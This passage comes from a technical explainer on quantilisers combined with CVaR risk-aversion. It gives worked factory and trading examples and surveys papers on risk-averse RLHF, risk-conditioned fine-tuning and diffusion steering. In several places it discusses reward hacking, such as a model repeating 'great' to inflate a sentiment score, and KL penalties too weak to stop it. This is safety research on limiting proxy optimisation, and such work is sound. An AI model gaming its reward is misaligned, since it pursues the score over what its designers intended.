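Kosoy proves that a best policy always exists and that, with the usual kind of discounting, it can base each decision on the current state alone, though it may have to randomise. A computer can find this policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the task, so the method is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, the policy is no longer a simple draw from the top fraction of γ, because the environment's rules limit how the agent can divide its time between states. The proofs also assume that the agent already knows those rules.

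### Rare disasters that the score records

A quantiliser that ranks actions by expected utility can favour a plan that occasionally ends in disaster, even when the score includes the disaster. Suppose a factory has two ways to run a process. The slow one earns 40 every day. The fast one earns 100 on 99% of days and causes an explosion on the other 1%, which scores −5,000. The fast one ranks first because it averages 49 a day.

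If human operators use the fast process on 5% of days, they cause an explosion about once every 2,000 days. A 0.1-quantiliser uses it on half of all days and causes an explosion about once every 200 days. A maximiser uses it every day and causes an explosion about once every 100 days.

The cap therefore applies to recorded disasters too, but it gives no more protection against them than against hidden ones. Within the top slice, the quantiliser does not favour the slow process over the fast one, even though the score contains enough information to tell them apart. A tail-averse agent with α = 0.05 would always choose the slow process, because the CVaR of the fast one is −920.

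## Does combining the two help?

The quantiliser in the factory would stop using the fast process if it ranked the two processes by their CVaR at α = 0.05 instead of their average return. The operators use the slow process on 95% of days, so the slow process would fill the whole top tenth, and the quantiliser would never cause an explosion. The quantiliser's average return would fall from 44.5 to 40.

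A quantiliser can work with any ranking, so designers can use CVaR as the score. There are two natural ways to do this, and they can lead to different choices.

### Two ways to combine them

The simpler way is to score each action by the CVaR of its own returns and draw from the top fraction q of the base distribution γ. This maximises the average CVaR of the chosen action under the cap:

max over Q ≤ γ/q of Σ Q(a) · CVaR(a)

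The other way treats the whole agent as one gamble. What it earns depends first on which action it draws, then on how that action turns out. The agent chooses its probabilities, under the same cap, to give these overall results the best CVaR:

max over Q ≤ γ/q of CVaR(return of an action drawn from Q)

For any given probabilities, the second quantity cannot exceed the first, because the CVaR of a mixture is at most the average of the CVaRs. Suppose there are three equally likely base actions and q = 2/3, so the agent can take each one at most half the time. With α = 0.1, they score as follows:

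| Action | Result | Own CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 with probability 99%, −100 with probability 1% | 35 |
| B | 30 for certain | 30 |
| C | 30 for certain | 30 |

Ranking each action by its own CVaR puts A first, so the agent takes A half the time and B or C otherwise. The average of the CVaRs is 32.5, but the CVaR of the overall results is 23.5. The second method never takes A. It chooses B and C with equal probability, which gives an overall CVaR of 30.

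The two methods disagree because the second has to use one trial boundary η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for all the actions. The best η for A alone is 50, but for the mixture it is 30. A falls short of 30 by 130 in 1% of cases, so it scores 30 − 1.3/0.1 = 17, well below the others. A's worst tenth looks tolerable on its own because it is mostly 50s, but in the mixture's worst tenth, 30s replace those 50s.

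Once η is fixed, the second method also just ranks actions and takes the top fraction q, so both combinations are quantilisers with an unusual score. The second describes the designers' position before the action is drawn, when they face both kinds of luck. The first is easier to compute because each action's score is independent of the others.

### The limit on hidden cost

Taylor's limit on expected hidden cost follows from the cap alone, so it holds however the agent ranks its actions. If the average hidden cost under γ is k, either combination has an expected hidden cost of at most k/q, as an ordinary quantiliser does.

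Ranking actions by CVaR does not lower the k/q limit on expected cost either. Under any ranking, some action gets its full allowance of probability, and if all of the hidden cost belongs to that action, the expected cost is exactly k/q.

The designers may also want to know the average hidden cost in the worst fraction α of runs. It is at most k/(qα), with α in the denominator because those runs can contain all the harm and the average covers only them. This bound also holds for every ranking.

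Ranking actions by CVaR instead of average utility changes how much proxy utility the agent earns under the quantiliser's cap. By Taylor's theorem on quantilisers, no ranking gives the agent more proxy utility on average under that cap than ranking by average utility, so a CVaR ranking can only match her guarantee or weaken it. It is an improvement only for designers who dislike losses in proxy utility more than their effect on the average would justify.

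### Results on the earlier examples

The earlier list of 1,000 actions included the gamble (260 or −20) and the harmful action (100 for certain, with a hidden cost of 10,000). With q = 0.1 and α = 0.1, changing the ranking has these effects:

| Ranking | Chance of −20 | Mean proxy utility | CVaR of overall results | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.5% | 21.8 | 18 | 100 |
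| CVaR of each action | 0 | 20.7 | 19 | 100 |

The gamble's CVaR is −20, so it drops to the bottom of the ranking and an action worth 10 replaces it in the top tenth. The harmful action stays because its return is certain. The second combination chooses the same actions here, because it needs one more besides the 99 that return at least 20 for certain, and a certain 10 worsens the overall tail less than the gamble does.

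The two combinations give different results if q falls to 0.05. An agent that ranks each action by its own CVaR puts the harmful action first and takes it 2% of the time, for an expected hidden cost of 200. Under the second combination, a return of 100 is no better than 20 if both lie outside the worst tenth of overall results, so 99 actions, including the harmful one, tie for 50 places. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* formally defines a quantiliser so that tied actions share the probability in proportion to their base probability. The agent then takes the harmful action about 1% of the time, for an expected hidden cost of about 101.

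This reduction comes from the tie-breaking rule. If the designers broke ties by average utility, the expected hidden cost would go back to 200.

In the trading example, ranking by CVaR makes the designers worse off on average. At q = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the government bonds replace the volatile share. The agent no longer has a 24.5% chance of losing 84 in a day, but its mean profit falls from 9.3 to 6.4. It still sends the fake orders 1% of the time, so the expected hidden cost is still 10.

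A milder version would give up less average profit. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* notes that some researchers use CVaR as a constraint instead of the objective. A quantiliser could do the same by ranking plans by average profit but placing every plan with a CVaR below −20 at the bottom of the list. The index fund, with a CVaR of −10, would then replace the volatile share, and the mean profit would be about 7.9.

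### When the combination helps more, and when it does nothing

The gain is much larger if the agent takes CVaR over possible reward functions instead of over random outcomes. Suppose the agent assigns a 0.5% probability to a reward function that subtracts 10,000 for the harmful action. That action's average score is still 50, so it stays in the top tenth. Its CVaR over the reward functions at α = 0.1 is −400, so ranking by CVaR removes it from the top tenth and the expected hidden cost falls from 100 to 0. The gamble stays because it averages 120 under every reward function, and the mean proxy utility is 20.9.

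Here the two ideas complement each other. The ranking removes harms that at least one reward function includes, and the cap limits harms that none includes. If the agent had never considered the charge, it would still take the harmful action only 1% of the time. A CVaR maximiser with the same reward functions would have no such limit if its preferred action turned out to be harmful.

Adding CVaR to a quantiliser makes no difference if every action's result is certain, because CVaR then ranks actions the same way the average does. This is usually the case when a language model chooses among finished replies to one prompt, since the reward model gives each reply a single score. For CVaR to have an effect, the designers would have to add a source of variation, such as several judges or a simulation of how different users might react.

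A CVaR ranking can also increase hidden harm, within the limit. If the slow process in the factory polluted a river and the score left this out, switching to the CVaR ranking would double the pollution, because the agent would use the slow process every day instead of every other day. If the fast process were the polluting one, the switch would end the pollution. CVaR favours reliable actions, and whether these do more or less hidden harm depends on the task.

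### The cost of simulation

To rank actions by CVaR, an agent must estimate how each one turns out in its worst cases. With q = 0.01, it needs about 100 draws from γ to expect one action in the top 1%. With α = 0.05, it needs about 20 simulated outcomes of each action to expect one in that action's worst 5%. Getting a single tail outcome per action therefore takes about 2,000 simulations, or 1/(qα), compared with 100 evaluations if each action's outcome were certain.

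With 20 simulations per action, the worst 5% is a single outcome, which is a poor basis for a ranking. There is also a 36% chance that none of the 20 comes from the action's true worst 5%. The factory's fast process, for example, causes an explosion on 1% of days, so 20 simulated days contain no explosion 82% of the time. The process then appears to earn 100 every day and ranks first. The chance of seeing no explosion falls to 13% with 200 simulated days and to less than 1% with 500. Simulating 100 actions 500 times each takes 50,000 simulations.

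Selection makes the problem worse. When an agent compares many actions using a few simulations of each, the actions with the best estimated CVaR tend to be those whose disasters did not appear in the simulations. This is regressional Goodhart, with the estimated CVaR as the proxy. The cap still holds, since the agent is choosing among draws from γ, but the agent may lose most of its protection against recorded losses.

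Designers can save computation by running careful simulations only for promising actions. The agent could draw 100 actions from γ, rank them by a rough estimate of the average, and go down the list until one passes a careful test of its CVaR. If most actions near the top are safe, only a few need hundreds of simulations. Since the agent always takes one of its 100 draws, no action can be more than 100 times as likely as it is under γ.

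Best-of-N sampling with an estimated CVaR as the score is a similar shortcut. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* that best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by exactly N · C^(N−1), where C is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than it does. With N = 10, a top answer becomes ten times as likely as under the base model, and a median one about a fiftieth as likely. Their method also trains the base model to suit best-of-N, and, as with RSPO, this factor does not limit how much the training changes the model.

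Another option is to search for bad outcomes deliberately. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model produces fewer bad answers to learn from as training improves it. They train a second model to produce low-scoring answers, then train the first model to make those answers less likely. In a toy experiment with two-token completions of a single prompt, standard training cut the probability of offensive words quickly and then stalled. The new method kept reducing it at almost the same average reward, but each training step took roughly twice as much computation. A quantiliser could use such a search to find the bad outcomes of each candidate action, although Zhao and colleagues did not try this.

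### CVaR with a penalty for leaving a reference model

No one appears to have published an experiment that ranks a quantiliser's actions by CVaR and compares the result with an ordinary quantiliser. The closest systems are generative models trained or steered with a CVaR objective and a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model's role is similar to that of a quantiliser's base distribution.

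All three systems described here build on a standard recipe for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on people's preferences, then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

**Risk-averse RLHF.** *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, is the work on difficult prompts mentioned earlier. Its method starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or harmless text. In each round, the model completes a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the completions, and training uses only the lowest-scoring share. As in CeSoR, this share starts as the whole batch and shrinks to α. The penalty applies to the same completions.

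They tried it on film reviews, which the model had to finish on a positive note, and on two sets of prompts that it had to continue without toxic language. The scores below are averages over the least favourable prompts, and higher is better:

| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
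| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The GPT-2 results for the two RLHF methods are averages over three training runs, while those for GPT-J, a larger model with 6 billion parameters, come from a single run. On film reviews, results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.51 for the risk-averse method. The tail in this table consists of bad prompts, so the numbers measure how well the model recovers from a bad start, not how bad its worst answer to a given prompt would be.

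The gains came with a slightly larger change to the model. Perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probability to a fixed set of real reviews, was 44.3 under ordinary RLHF and 47.4 for the risk-averse model. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the risk-averse model had to adjust more aggressively. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward on 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6, so a smaller α did not keep the model closer to its starting point.

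They did check for one form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high sentiment score by repeating a word such as "great". Their model did not do this, and its completions were about as long as those from ordinary RLHF, or longer.

**Risk-conditioned fine-tuning.** A model trained this way is tied to one value of α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose how cautious it is when using it. The method replaces sorting with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and a small network learns the boundary η for each prompt and α.

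Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with further tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained it at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between. On a task that required harmless answers, scored by a harm model, the CVaR results were:

| Model | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
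| Risk-averse RLHF trained for the α tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model, which had about 1% more parameters, nearly matched separate models trained for each α. Telling an untrained model in its prompt how cautious to be worked far less well, scoring 0.98 at α = 0.2.

The objective itself has an odd property. Liu and colleagues subtract the penalty from each answer's reward before taking the CVaR, so what they maximise is the CVaR of a net score,

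reward − β × log(probability of the answer / its probability under the reference model)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each half the time, and β = 1. The ideal policy under ordinary RLHF gives the better answer 73% of the time. The better answer's net score is then 1 − ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.62, and the worse answer's is 0 − ln(0.27/0.5) = 0.62. The two scores are equal, so this policy's net score has no bad tail.

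The same is true with any number of answers. The ideal RLHF policy equalises the net scores, so its CVaR equals its average at every α. Every other policy has a lower average, and its CVaR can't exceed that average. A perfectly trained model that could represent any policy would therefore learn the same policy at every α. Liu and colleagues do find that the answers change with α, so the effect presumably comes from limits on what a small model can represent or from incomplete training. If so, it could shrink in larger models.

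*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the penalty outside the CVaR. In the two-answer example, with α = 0.1 and the same penalty strength, the ideal policy would give the worse answer less than 0.01% of the time instead of 27%.

They work with diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. They leave the model unchanged and steer the steps. Their objective, stated for costs, is

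(1 − λ) × average cost + λ × CVaR of the cost + penalty strength × KL divergence

where λ sets the weight on the tail and the divergence covers the whole sequence of steps. They prove that once the boundary η is fixed, the best way to steer follows directly, so the remaining problem is to find a single number. This is the second combination with a KL penalty in place of the cap, since it applies CVaR to the overall results and uses one η for all of them. They contrast it with RS-Diffuser, a planning method that uses the CVaR of each candidate plan, as the first combination does.

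With λ = 1, the solution resembles a quantiliser. All outputs with a cost below η become more likely by the same factor, and above η this factor falls exponentially as cost rises. If the tail is the worst 20% and costs vary continuously, the best η leaves 80% of the steered model's outputs below it. If a quarter of the original model's outputs had costs that low, each would become 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 times as likely. However, the designers do not choose this factor in advance, and it can be very large if outputs that good are rare in the original model.

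Liang and Yu compared their sampler with one that uses the average cost, on images of a cat from Stable Diffusion. One reward was for images that compress well and the other for aesthetic quality. Higher is better, and the tail is the worst 20%:

| Reward | Measure | Original model | Average-cost steering | CVaR steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressibility | Mean | −96.0 | −73.0 | −67.1 |
| Compressibility | Tail | −123.4 | −89.7 | −78.4 |
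| Aesthetic quality | Mean | 5.88 | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Aesthetic quality | Tail | 5.46 | 5.52 | 5.53 |

The tail improved clearly for compressibility and only slightly for aesthetic quality. CVaR steering's better means are surprising, because average-cost steering optimises the mean and CVaR steering doesn't. Liang and Yu note that their objective does not guarantee such a gain. If both samplers had found their exact optimum at the same penalty strength, CVaR steering could have achieved a better mean only by moving further from the original model. Both samplers rely on estimates, so some of the gain may have another cause. In a separate test on artificial data, CVaR steering gave a better trade-off between avoiding high costs and staying likely under the original model.

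### Why the penalty is weaker than a cap

A KL penalty discourages a large average departure from the reference model, but it can allow a huge increase in the probability of one rare output. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, and training raises it to 1%. If all the hidden cost comes from this answer, the expected hidden cost rises by a factor of 10,000. The KL divergence is only 0.08, because the answer is still rare. A 0.5-quantiliser, which can at most double the expected hidden cost, has a KL divergence of 0.69.

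In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report other researchers' argument that KL penalties can be too weak to prevent reward hacking. The proposed alternative is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average squared factor under the reference model, minus 1. It is 100 for the change just described and 1 for the 0.5-quantiliser, so it ranks the two correctly. Hsu and colleagues also derive a bound on the harm from the reward model's errors that grows with √(1 + χ²) times the typical size of those errors on the reference model's answers. This bound plays the same role as k/q does for a quantiliser.

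A strong χ² penalty can keep a model from finding unusually good answers. The paper's method therefore adjusts the penalty between KL and χ² for each prompt, depending on how the reward scores are distributed near the top. The "tails" in the paper's title are thus the best-scoring answers, whereas CVaR concerns the worst ones.

The experiments on the three CVaR systems measured recorded scores. Chaudhary and colleagues used sentiment and toxicity classifiers, and Liang and Yu used the rewards that guided the images. An image may compress well because it has lost detail, which the compressibility score would not penalise. Liu and colleagues also had a separate language model, Gemma 4, judge the answers for safety. Its judgements broadly agreed with the original scores, which makes it less likely that their system had merely exploited a quirk of its reward model. Liu and colleagues still name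 reward hacking as a risk and leave human evaluation to future work. Unlike Carey's tests of quantilisers, none of these tests included a known harm that the training score omitted.
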